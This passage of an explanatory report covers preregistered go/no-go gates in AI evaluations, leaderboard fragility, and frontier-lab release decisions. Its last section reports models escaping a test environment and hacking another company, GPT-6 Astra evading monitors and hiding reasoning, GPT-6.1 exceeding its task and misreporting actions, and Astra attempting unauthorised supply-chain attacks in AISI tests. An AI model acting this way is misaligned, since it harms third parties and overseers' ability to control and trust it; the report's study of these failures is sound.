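For a simple average, a scenario's influence is (x − m)/n, so the 30-point scenario in the invented campaign has an influence of 25.67/12 = 2.14. The approximation therefore gives an average of 2.2 points without that scenario, close to the true value of 2.0.

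To test whether the leading model keeps its place, the method works as follows:

1. Fit the scores to all the votes and choose the rival closest to the leader.
2. Calculate every vote's influence on the gap between the two.
3. Remove the permitted number of votes, starting with those that do most to keep the leader ahead.
4. Fit the scores again without those votes and check whether the order has changed.
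5. If it hasn't, repeat with the next closest rival.

Step 4 is an exact recalculation, so any reversal the method finds is real. But the approximation can choose the wrong votes, so the method can miss a reversal. Checking about 50,000 votes took less than three minutes on a personal computer.

### How few votes can change the winner

The table gives the number of votes or matches whose removal was enough to change first place.

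| Dataset | Who decided | Removed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | Game results | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | Users | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | Users | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | Users | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
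| ATP tennis | Match results | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | Human experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

In the historical Chatbot Arena data, two versions of GPT-4 held the top two places. Removing two votes moved one of them, GPT-4-1106-preview, from second place to first. Both votes were losses, to models ranked 43rd and 45th. A shortage of data does not explain the change, since GPT-4-1106-preview had taken part in more comparisons than any other model.

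Random removals had far less effect. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, or about 575, the same model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. On every other dataset, the leader stayed first in all 100. The leaderboard's operators also publish a ranking in which models with overlapping confidence intervals can share a place. That ranking was harder to change, but removing 29 votes (0.05%) still changed which models shared first place.

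Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench was more robust because experts judged the answers to 80 carefully designed questions, but they did not test this explanation. A simpler one is that rankings are harder to reverse when the scores are further apart, and MT-bench compared only six models, with GPT-4 ahead of Claude-v1. The AI-judged version of MT-bench was also much more robust than the crowdsourced leaderboards, even though no experts voted in it.

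In MIT News, senior author Tamara Broderick said that many of the influential votes may have been user errors, such as misclicks. That is plausible for some of them, but the method selects votes with unexpected outcomes, so they will often look like mistakes. Dropping 17 of nearly 110,000 basketball games also changed the top team, and those results contain no misclicks, so a ranking may be fragile simply because the contest was close.

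### Why large datasets fail more easily

Removing the worst 1% becomes a harsher test as the dataset grows. If the data are normally distributed, removing the highest 1% lowers the average by about 0.027 standard deviations, whatever the sample size. But the standard error of the average shrinks with more data, and is only about 0.004 standard deviations for 57,000 items. Removing 1% of the data could therefore reverse a result more than six standard errors above zero, which is far too large to attribute to chance. With 100 items, removing the highest one would typically lower the average by only a quarter of a standard error.

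A small standard error means the result would probably change little if the team had collected a different random sample of similar items. The result could still depend on a small, unusual part of the data, perhaps one that would be absent where people use the model. The removal test checks for this dependence.

The invented campaign's result can also depend on a small number of runs. Suppose the models behave as intended in 864 of 1,200 runs under condition A and 812 of 1,200 under condition B, a pooled advantage of 4.3 points for A. Removing 24 of the failed runs under condition B, or 1% of all 2,400 runs, would bring the advantage below 3 points. This would happen even if A led by the same 4.3 points in every scenario and the campaign comfortably passed the leave-one-scenario-out test.

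### Duplicates that protect each other

Removing one scenario at a time can miss a result that depends on two similar scenarios. Suppose two of the 12 scenarios are wordings of the same request, with an advantage of 16 points each, and the other ten have an advantage of 2 points each. The average is again 4.3. The campaign passes because removing either wording leaves an average of 3.3, but removing both leaves 2.0.

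The organisers should therefore also remove whole groups of related scenarios. A group can consist of near-duplicates identified by the distinctness checks, or of scenarios that share a template, author or source. The groups have to be in the frozen plan, like the rule for merging duplicates. The influence approximation has a similar weakness, because it estimates each vote's influence separately and can underestimate the combined effect of votes that support one another.

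Dropping one scenario cannot reveal a fault that all the scenarios share. In a separate check of four models on three benchmarks, Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag". In 4 of the 12 model-benchmark combinations, the swap reversed which kind of error the model mostly made. All the benchmarks used the same prompt format, so dropping them one at a time could not have exposed this problem.

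### The cost of requiring every removal to pass

Each additional removal gives a sound campaign another chance to fail, as with Pollanen's pass-all gates. Suppose A's true advantage is the same in all 12 scenarios, and the models behave as intended in about 70% of runs. With ten models and ten runs per model in each condition, each scenario's measured advantage has a standard error of about 6.5 points. The table shows the approximate probability of passing the 3-point threshold.

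| True advantage | Full average only | After removing any one scenario | After removing any two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 30% | 15% | 7% |
| 3 points | 50% | 31% | 18% |
| 5 points | 86% | 71% | 55% |
| 7 points | 98% | 95% | 88% |

When the true advantage is 5 points in every scenario, it does not depend on any one scenario, yet the frozen gate would stop the campaign 29% of the time. In campaigns like these, the gate has much the same effect as raising the threshold for the full average to 4 points.

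The organisers could reduce these false fails by setting a lower threshold for the recomputed averages. If they required 3 points on the full data and 2.5 after each removal, a campaign with a true advantage of 5 points would pass about 79% of the time. The campaign with one 30-point scenario would still fail, because its average without that scenario is 2.0. More runs in each cell would also help by reducing the noise in each scenario's result.

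A result can rightly fail this test even when the effect is real. The 30-point advantage is more than four standard errors above the advantage in the other scenarios, so it is unlikely to be noise. Condition A may work extremely well in that scenario and barely matter elsewhere. The general claim should fail, but the organisers can report the effect in that scenario as a finding to retest with new prompts.

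### A warning or a failed gate

Huang and colleagues treat fragility as a warning. They urge people to check leaderboards before publishing results, but they do not propose withholding a ranking that fails the check. This is reasonable when the items are individual votes, because in practice nobody loses exactly the two most damaging votes out of 57,477. Any fixed limit is also partly arbitrary, and six of the nine datasets in the table, including decades of basketball results, would have failed a limit of 1%.

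The argument for a binding gate is stronger when the items are scenarios, because the organisers choose a dozen from the many they could have written. Another team might easily have left out the one that decided the result, and a claim that A works in general should not depend on that choice. Warnings are also easy to ignore because leaderboard readers mainly notice which model came first.

Jia acknowledges that requiring a result to pass every test can turn evidence for a weaker claim into a negative verdict, and recommends reading the verdict alongside the exploratory results. A sensible gate would require general claims to survive the removal of scenario groups, while the vote-level result would appear as a warning beside the ranking. If a handful of votes could reverse the order of two models, the leaderboard could show the models as tied. Its operators should not delete the influential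 votes, because deciding which votes to delete after seeing the ranking would let them choose the winner.

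## What research campaigns did after a gate failed

When a gate fails, organisers can apply a stop rule, which ends or pauses the campaign, or a restriction rule, which lets it continue with fewer models, fewer scenarios or weaker claims. Zhu and Zhang stopped both of their campaigns before reaching the research question. Other teams skipped later stages, discarded a pilot, reported a hypothesis as unsupported, weakened their claims or replaced the rule. Most of these cases come from small experiments in 2026 on how models work.

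### Later stages left unrun

Zhang and Lu (2026), in *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using*, tested whether models that can report a fact about a picture can also use it. In one test, a model saw a room and had to work out how many objects of one kind there would be after two changes described in words. When asked directly, Qwen3.5-9B gave the right starting count in 100 of 160 cases, but it got the final count wrong in 50 of those 100. When told the starting count, it got the final count right in all 50.

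Zhang and Lu then looked for the place inside the model where the starting count could make a difference. They copied the model's internal activity from a run where it was given the count into a run where it was not, one position at a time. They tried 32 positions on 48 scenes, chose the two most promising, and tested those on 32 other scenes. Under the frozen gate, a position had to pass ten checks before they would start a finer search or repeat the work on other model sizes.

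Both positions failed the same three checks. Some control runs were missing, and the lower confidence limit on the benefit over a control was below zero. The third check was meant to catch interventions that only copied an answer from another scene. It allowed at most 25% of the model's answers to match the other scene's, and the two positions had 10 and 9 matches out of 26. But 9 of the 26 answers already matched before the intervention, so an intervention that did nothing would also have failed. Zhang and Lu pointed this out but kept the threshold, and they stopped because the other two failures were enough.

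Neither position corrected any of the 17 wrong answers in the final test. The frozen gate did not check for corrections, and Zhang and Lu did not add such a check afterwards. They marked both positions "NO_GO", listed the later stages as not run, and gave the reason. They do not claim to have shown that no position would work. By the zero-failure formula, 0 corrections in 17 cases is compatible with a true correction rate of up to 16%.

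Readers can easily mistake an unrun stage for another negative result. To avoid this, *A Calibrated Test of Internal Action Maps* (2026) labels a failed gate "NOT SUPPORTED", a stage blocked by an earlier failure "NOT TESTED", and a stage without a usable observation "UNTESTABLE". Under its rules, later diagnostic results cannot change a frozen verdict.

Haiyue Zhang's *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026) examined methods for estimating how much each step of an AI agent's work contributed to the outcome. A short pilot trained one copy of a model with hindsight information, such as how the task ended, and another copy without it. A more expensive training experiment would follow only if the copies differed by at least 5 percentage points after six training updates, with the same copy ahead throughout. The copy with hindsight was 1.6 points ahead after three updates and 1.6 points behind after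 six, so Zhang did not run the more expensive experiment.

The stop saved money, but the pilot provides little evidence about whether hindsight helps. Its 95% interval ran from 10 points worse to 7 points better. With that much noise, a real 5-point benefit would reach the threshold only about half the time. Only 7 of 96 groups of training attempts contained both better and worse outcomes, so the model had little to learn from. Haiyue Zhang therefore describes the value of hindsight as unestablished rather than absent.

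### A failed pilot and its successors

In *CogEEGAgent*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that chooses and runs analyses of EEG recordings, which measure electrical activity in the brain. Before the main campaign, they froze the design of a pilot and allowed themselves to run it once. The agent completed 40 tasks and released results for 33. The frozen rule required the released numbers to match a reference calculation to within 10⁻¹⁰, and only 13 of the 33 results did.

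The verdict was "No-Go". The team kept the tolerance, although they could plausibly have argued for relaxing it because errors in the tenth decimal place would not change any conclusion about the brain. They left the pilot out of every positive result and risk estimate, and preserved the record of the failure. Their next campaign used a different design and a tolerance of 10⁻¹², a hundred times stricter.

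That campaign needed three attempts. The first crashed after using up its single permitted run, and the second crashed because the program searched the wrong folder. For the third, Hou and colleagues changed only the identifiers, random seeds and connecting code, and kept the candidate analyses, statistics and thresholds the same. This attempt passed, and an independent program reproduced all its numbers exactly.

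Both crashes happened before any scientific result existed, so they did not give the team extra chances to pass by luck, as repeated attempts at a scored gate would have. The successful campaign did not answer the pilot's original question, because the pilot studied two brain responses, P3 and N170, and the later campaign studied three others.

Repeating a test through the same software may repeat the software's faults. In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, Xu and Chen (2026) studied harnesses, which are the prompts, token limits and answer-reading code around a model. They introduced known defects one at a time, then ran a replication through the same software. In 9 of the 20 cases they could evaluate, the replication reproduced the false result. A second attempt therefore needs new data and an inspection of the software.

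### One false release

A kill rule is a stop rule that a single event can trigger. İşcan (2026), in *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning*, used three kill rules to detect faulty runs of a system for setting up sensors. The system reads a written requirement and works out what a sensor measures and which direction counts as positive. A language model can propose an answer, but a separate program releases it only if it follows from the text and, where needed, a user's reply to one question. The rules prohibited a follow-up question when the text was contradictory, required exactly one record for each task and turn, and required the program to reach the same decision when it repeated any recorded one.

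One violation of rules like these is enough to stop a campaign, because correct software should never break them. But even an acceptable system may release a few wrong answers. If 1% of released answers are false, a rule that stops at the first false answer would end a campaign of 146 releases 77% of the time.

Before anyone wrote the test tasks, İşcan set a criterion for judging the claim that at most 5% of releases were false. The claim would be "supported" if the upper confidence limit was at or below 5%, "refuted" if the lower limit was above 5%, and "inconclusive" otherwise. The system released answers for 83 of 144 tasks and none was false, so the upper limit was 3.5% and the claim was "supported". A later campaign outside the benchmark had one false release among 146, and İşcan did not extend the benchmark's verdict to it.

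The frozen criterion can give a better verdict for two false releases than for one. The later result, one false release in 146, has an upper limit of 3.2%, lower than in the first campaign. The criterion would still have changed the verdict to "inconclusive", because it does so whenever all the false releases come from one physical system, as a single false release always does. Two false releases from different systems would give an upper limit of about 4.2% and a verdict of "supported". İşcan could have found this problem before the freeze by calculating the verdict for zero, one, two and three false releases.

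### Negative verdicts and weakened claims

Panossian reported the verdict NOT_SUPPORTED for both stages of the SPECFORM trial, which compared structured instructions with ordinary prose. The trial applied 27 criteria to each stage under each of two ways of scaling the data, for a total of 108 evaluations. All 108 had to pass, but only 19 did.

The theory predicted that, under the structured format, two models' programs for the same account would be easy to match. The matching score had to reach 0.80 to pass the gate, but it stayed between 0.469 and 0.523, about what guessing would give. In the second stage, the structured format did make the two models' programs more alike, as predicted, and under one scaling the effect passed the strictest significance test. Under the other scaling, it was about a tenth as large and missed the required minimum. The failed gate ruled out the general claim,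 but Panossian still reported both figures and released the data from both stages.

Like Pollanen's pass-all gates, the same rule would have made it hard for a true theory to pass. Even if each evaluation had a 99% chance of passing, 108 independent evaluations would all pass only 34% of the time. The evaluations in this trial overlapped, which would have raised that figure.

Xu and Chen preregistered four studies of harnesses. In the fourth, they failed to store hashes of the rendered inputs before the first replication call, and they recorded this deviation after they knew the results. They therefore restricted their claims by labelling every result of the fourth study descriptive, while the first three studies kept their status.

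This consequence fits the fault. The missing hashes are not evidence that anyone changed the inputs, but without them readers cannot check. The restriction also made little difference, because most of the fourth study's findings would have been uncertain even without the deviation. The study tested whether an automated search for better harnesses neglects the rarer of two answers, and whether a more balanced scoring rule or a different way of choosing among the candidates would help. Both remedies improved the estimated success rate on the rarer answer in all four tests, but five of the eight intervals included zero, as did all eight intervals for accuracy averaged over the two answers.

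### Claims written for failure in advance

Before collecting data for *Located but Not Releasable*, Xining Xun wrote down what to claim and what to do next for each possible failure. The study used a small language model that tends to mistake correlation for causation. Earlier work had found the right causal information in the model's internal activity, and Xun wanted to make the model use it.

All three gates in the first stage failed.

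| What the gate checked | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Test problems with a measurable effect | At least 25 of 50 | 11 of 50 |
| Similarity of the model's activity for two kinds of evidence | At least 0.7 | 0.061 to 0.068 |
| Detection of the causal signal in new kinds of problem | Above a preset floor | Worst score 0.366, where guessing gives 0.5 |

These failures ruled out reading the answer from the model's activity, so the next stage replaced parts of that activity. That stage met its criteria, and the best replacement produced on average 89% of the intended change in behaviour. The final stage added a detector that was meant to trigger the correction automatically when the model needed it, but the detector missed all 2,400 cases that needed correction.

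Xun then archived an amended plan and tested the correction without the detector. The test measured how strongly the model still leaned towards the misleading answer, and the score had to fall to 0.08 or below. It fell from 0.382 to 0.264, and Xun reported a second failure. A pass would have been credible because the amended plan kept the original threshold and the detector was known to be faulty.

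Writing the claims in advance prevents arguments over wording after a failure, but a long series of stages still gives a study several chances to find something that passes. The successful stage covered only 48 (8%) of the 608 problems Xun screened, because the rest did not meet the eligibility criteria. Those criteria were fixed in advance and required at least 40 eligible problems, so the scope was not narrowed after the fact. Still, a reader who sees only the 89% could miss how few of the problems it covers.

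### When a team overrides its own rule

In *Two tests of phase-structure features for transition prediction*, Chachamovits (2026) gives an unusually full account of a replaced gate. Chachamovits tested whether certain patterns in a model's internal activity help predict when misleading text will change its answer. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. The first study failed its gate because adding these patterns as features raised AUROC by 0.0009, and the gate required at least 0.05.

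For the second study, a protocol signed on 11 August 2026 divided the data into blocks. The team would develop 15 versions of the predictor on five blocks, choose among them on a sixth and test the chosen one once on a seventh. On 9 September, the team applied a different gate to the five development blocks. A version could advance if the new features improved the average score, improved it in at least four of the five blocks, and had a positive average effect across the blocks. By then, the development results had shown gains of no more than thousandths. Chachamovits found no amendment authorising the change.

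None of the 15 versions advanced. Only one had a positive average gain (0.0003), and that version improved the score in three blocks. The planned selection and final test did not take place. Chachamovits kept the gate as applied, listed how it differed from the signed protocol, and labelled the analysis retrospective.

The negative result is still fairly credible because the replacement gate was lenient. If useless features were equally likely to raise or lower the score in each block, one version would meet the four-of-five condition 19% of the time, and at least one of 15 independent versions would do so 96% of the time. The real chance was lower because most of the versions used neighbouring layers of the same model, but a pass would still have been very weak evidence that the features helped. The label identifies the rule the analysis used, but it cannot replace the signed plan's check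 on data not used to tune the predictor.

An override can also correct a bad rule. *AdaptAD* (2026), which presents a system for identifying the stage of Alzheimer's disease from medical data, compared two image models under a frozen rule that the challenger had to beat the existing model by at least 0.01 on a validation score. An automatic guard meant to catch failed training kept stopping the challenger's runs, although their scores were good. The team switched the guard off in a dated amendment. The challenger then lost, scoring 0.765 against the existing model's 0.781.

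Without the amendment, the challenger would have lost because of a software fault. The team looked at validation scores before making the exception, which would have been a concern if the challenger had won. Two days after the amendment, they locked the method by recording hashes of 71 files. They then ran the external test once, using a script that blocks a second run.

Whether a labelled exception protects readers depends on the reason for the gate. Suppose the invented campaign ends with 105 valid cells, three short of its completion threshold, and the reviewer lets the organisers compare conditions A and B anyway. If A leads by 5 points in the valid cells, the difference in the 15 missing cells would have to average below −11 points to bring A's overall lead under 3. The organisers could reasonably defend an exception if nothing suggests that A did that badly in the missing cells. If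 A leads by only 3.5 points, an average just below −0.5 would be enough. The label "incomplete data" would be accurate in both cases, but readers would need the calculation to judge whether the missing cells matter.

If the reviewer sees the comparison before deciding whether to grant an exception, exceptions may go mostly to campaigns with welcome results, and the gate's calculated error rates no longer apply. The reviewer should therefore decide from the list of missing cells alone, and the organisers should publish the calculation with the result.

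### Stopping compared with restricting

An early stop can avoid most of a campaign's testing. In the invented campaign, all three gates come after the 2,400 runs, so a failure saves no testing. If the organisers checked completion after the first two scenarios, they would have used 400 runs and could still avoid the other 2,000. A late stop can only prevent a claim, and organisers can usually do that by restricting the claim and publishing the data instead.

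Stopping also loses information. Zhang and Lu stopped, so they do not know what their finer search would have found. Xun continued after three failures and learned which part of the method worked. Medical trials use an amber zone between stop and go for similar reasons.

The main danger of restricting the scope is that a team can keep narrowing it until something passes. Suppose condition A has no real advantage in any of the 12 scenarios, and the measured advantage in each has a standard error of 6.5 points, as calculated earlier. After missing the 3-point threshold, the organisers could remove the scenarios where A did worst until the remaining ones pass.

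| Scenarios removed after seeing the results | Chance that the average reaches 3 points |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Up to 1 | 14% |
| Up to 2 | 27% |
| Up to 3 | 41% |

Each removal might sound reasonable, perhaps because a prompt was ambiguous or a scenario was unlike the others. Together they could raise the false-pass rate from 5% to 41%. A restriction rule avoids this if the organisers list the permitted smaller claims, such as "English-language scenarios only", before the runs and choose among them without looking at which one passes.

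Stopping is better when a validity gate shows that the instrument does not work, because its results would not support even a narrower claim. Narrowing the claim makes more sense when the measurements are sound but cover less than the organisers planned. For example, if the ten models in the invented campaign fail the distinctness gate because they are too alike, the results still describe those ten models.

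### How far the case reports reach

The teams behind these studies chose to publish their failures, so the cases cannot show how often teams obey a failed gate. A team that quietly changed its threshold would appear in the literature as a success, and a team that gave up might not appear at all. Nobody knows how many gate failures go unreported. To find out, researchers would need to record every campaign in a registry at the start and later ask for its outcome, as the audits of medical pilot trials did on a smaller scale.

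Readers also have to trust several authors about when they fixed their rules. *Located but Not Releasable* records its hashes in the study's own log, and the *AdaptAD* team recorded its own file hashes at the lock. Outsiders can check Panossian's dates more easily because the plan has timestamps from external services. Xu and Chen registered their fourth study on the Open Science Framework.

It is also unclear whether the stops were correct, because no team ran a blocked stage to check. A funder could find out by letting a random sample of failed campaigns continue, with the original verdict still in force. Most of these teams had little to lose from a negative result except a more attractive paper. A company with a launch date would be under much more pressure.

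### What a consequence clause should state

A consequence clause should state what action follows a failure, who takes it, and what work may continue. It should also state who may override the rule, what that person may see before deciding, and what must change in a second attempt. The invented campaign's plan gives detail only on the action. Its organisers could complete it as follows.

| Gate | If it fails | Override | Second attempt |
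|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | Publish the missing cells and their causes; do not compare A with B | Outside reviewer, before anyone sees the comparison | One rerun of cells lost to provider errors, with the original settings |
| Distinct models | Limit the claim to the ten named models | None | Add models under a written selection rule and recalculate with all of them |
| Dropped scenario | Make no general claim; name the scenarios that matter | None | New scenarios and new runs, reported beside the first result |

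Only the completion gate allows an override, because the reviewer can judge missing data without knowing which condition won. If either of the other two gates fails, the organisers can still make a smaller claim, so they have less need for an exception. Every override should be dated, signed and explained, and the original verdict should stay in the report.

If the completion gate fails, the organisers may rerun lost cells, because a provider error has nothing to do with how well A performed. But they should not rerun a cell just because its score looks wrong. If the software caused the failure, they should fix it and test the fix on practice prompts before using the second attempt.

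The dropped-scenario gate needs a limit on attempts. If A has no real advantage, one campaign's average reaches 3 points about 5% of the time, and at least one of two independent campaigns does so about 11% of the time. To keep the overall chance near 5%, the organisers would have to raise the threshold to about 3.6 points for both attempts before the first one begins. If they raised it only after a failure, the first attempt would have had the easier threshold.

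## Go or no-go decisions on AI releases

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that describes the severe harms the company tests for and what it will do if a model could cause them. These frameworks are the closest thing the leading developers have to release gates. Most of the thresholds are written descriptions, and the company that wants to release the model also decides whether the model fits them.

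### Three safety frameworks

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in areas such as cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one at the Critical level could create new routes. A model that crosses a threshold can still be released, but it must also pass a second gate, on safeguards. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and a Critical one needs them during development as well.

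OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets it if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when told only the general goal. The threshold doesn't define "many" or specify how often the model has to succeed. The gate on safeguards, which must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, has no number either. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the safeguards and makes a recommendation, but management makes the final decision.

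OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on legal compliance, does use numerical thresholds for computing power. These help determine which models the rules cover, but they don't show whether a model is safe to release.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, also starts from capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks without extra protection. The company then makes "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" (Google DeepMind, 2025) based on an overall assessment. ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a third-party summary, adds that an internal body must approve a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting) before broad deployment. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new governance section thin and criticises the framework's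 reliance on internal judgement.

Anthropic has moved furthest from a fixed gate. The first version of its policy, in 2023, defined capability levels and the protections each one required, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Much of what the current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), fixes in advance concerns reporting, such as when risk reports are due, what they contain and how outside reviewers are selected. It presents its industry-wide safety measures as recommendations.

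### A threshold crossed and a model released

OpenAI applied its Critical threshold for the first time in the summer of 2026. In July, two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training after that incident. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that a different model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

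OpenAI based its final judgement on several kinds of evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led assessments, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took control of the computer running it. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release.

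GPT-6 Astra came out two days later. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited group of organisations would get it first, and that paying ChatGPT users and developers would follow within days. OpenAI kept the strongest cybersecurity abilities for a small group of testers. Crossing the highest threshold led to a delay, more safeguards and restricted access, but the public release followed within weeks.

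The announcement included results for the model's safeguards. For example, the model refused 91.5% of hacking requests that used tricks to get past its safety training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The announcement did not give a pass mark, so readers cannot tell whether a refusal rate of 85% would have delayed the release.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, because it had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When instructed to evade OpenAI's monitors in tests, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI released the model anyway, citing better results on its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

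### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised task and telling users what work it had done (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, and misreported its actions.

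Jain also said that GPT-6.1 was better than earlier models at avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult, but that persistence can lead a model to go beyond what the user allowed. A gate on staying within scope therefore needs to be paired with a gate on finishing the work, because a model that did nothing would pass the scope gate.

OpenAI had announced in advance what it would test, but not the level required to pass. In August it said it now required "stronger evidence of aligned behavior", and in September it mentioned strengthened alignment thresholds and an alignment evaluation that could block a model from internal use. None of these announcements gave a measure and a number that an outsider could apply. After the decision, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford noted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that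 the company had not publicly stated what its criteria meant.

The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* gives the most specific detail, citing a Wall Street Journal report that GPT-6.1 did worse than the previous version on two unnamed safety evaluations. How much this means depends on how large the declines were and how many evaluations were run. Suppose a company runs 20 independent evaluations and counts a decline only if it is significant at the 5% level. A new model as safe as the old one would still show at least two declines about 26% of the time. OpenAI may have seen large declines, but the count alone does not establish this.

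Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that OpenAI would investigate the cause and keep refining the underlying model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes a process in which a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before public release. The company had also introduced safety cases. Its board's Safety and Security Committee may oversee the decisions.

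An outsider would need both models' scores on the same two evaluations, and the pass marks, to confirm that GPT-6.2 met the standard GPT-6.1 had missed. Even then, a better score could come from training aimed at those tests. Barez warned about this and asked for evidence that any improvement holds beyond those tests. A second attempt at a release gate therefore needs some new tests, just as a second attempt at a research gate needs new data.

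### Claude Mythos and restricted access

Anthropic first withheld its Claude Mythos model from the public and later released a version of it. This resembles the amber zone in a medical pilot trial. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an early version, Claude Mythos Preview, and reported further progress on hacking puzzles and a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks.

The later release could mean that the safeguards had improved, that the public version was less dangerous, or that Anthropic had become willing to accept more risk. Test results for the public version with its safeguards in place would help distinguish between these explanations.

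Restricting who can use a model mainly protects against malicious users. It is less effective when the model oversteps its instructions, because that can happen to a trusted user too. In October, AISI published an investigation into why Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised attack during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests. AISI is the kind of specialist organisation that would normally qualify for restricted access.

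### An outside comparison with no pass rule

On the day OpenAI announced its decision on GPT-6.1, AISI published *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026). It compared GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had already released. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker plants malicious code in software that the target uses. Each model had to solve a difficult hacking exercise while staying within a stated part of a network. Earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident.

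The team used a language model to write 100 scenarios and ran each one five times, with up to 200 turns per run. Another AI model simulated the computers and the people, so no real system was at risk. Most scenarios began with a summary of earlier work, which let the team test the late stages of a long task without running all of it. The team switched off OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards to see what the tested model would do without them.

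GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside software project in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which the team tested on fewer scenarios. Some runs ended while the model was still trying to create a fake account, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

The gap between 29% and 6% is too large to be noise. With 90 scenarios, it would be more than four standard errors even if the five runs of each scenario counted as one. The gap also doesn't depend on the ten scenarios that had most often provoked GPT-6 Astra in early testing. The model attempted the attack in 26 of 50 runs on those ten, so if the 29% covers all 100 scenarios, leaving them out lowers that figure only to about 26%.

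OpenAI's own test had ranked the same two models in the opposite order. OpenAI placed tempting targets beside very hard hacking tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol went after them in 56% of tests while GPT-6 Astra never did. A gate would have favoured GPT-6 Astra if it were based on OpenAI's test and GPT-5.6 Sol if it were based on AISI's.

Part of the explanation may be how clearly the instructions set the limits. OpenAI emphasised the model's compliance with explicit restrictions, whereas AISI's standard instructions listed the permitted networks without ruling out everything else. When Souly and colleagues added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the ten most provocative scenarios, attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. In the original version of those scenarios, GPT-6 Astra requested permission at least once in 82% of runs. Every request got the same automatic reply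 to use its best judgement, which the model treated as approval in 44% of runs.

GPT-6 Astra may also have behaved differently because it suspected it was in a simulation. It sometimes gave this as a reason for attacking, and it appeared to raise the possibility more often than the older models did. Souly and colleagues say this suspicion may explain part of the increase, but they still consider the behaviour a failure to follow instructions.

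AISI set no pass rule for the comparison. The team sorted the runs into stages of attack by hand after seeing them, and the report recommends isolation and monitoring but doesn't state a rate at which a developer should withhold a model. The report came out 25 days after GPT-6 Astra's release, although an early version of the test had contributed to OpenAI's safety report. A regulator who wanted to turn the test into a gate would first have to decide whether it applies to the model alone or to the model with its safeguards on, since OpenAI judges the two together under its framework.

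### Should thresholds bind in advance?

Some critics want developers to commit to thresholds that outsiders can check. Barez welcomed the decision on GPT-6.1 but said such choices should not depend solely on "the company's voluntary process". Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called for governments to set enforceable limits. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, says the framework is not "much of a commitment", partly because it barely covers the evaluations that would show whether a model had crossed a threshold.

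Others prefer to leave more to informed judgement. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal post by a member of Anthropic's staff, defends the move away from "hard commitments". It points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy, and had said it might do so if competitors did not make similar commitments. Google DeepMind takes a similar approach by using overall assessments. The main argument for judgement is that tests cannot reveal everything a model might do in a new situation. Barez accepts this too, but the two sides disagree about whether the uncertainty calls for more discretion or for tighter outside control.

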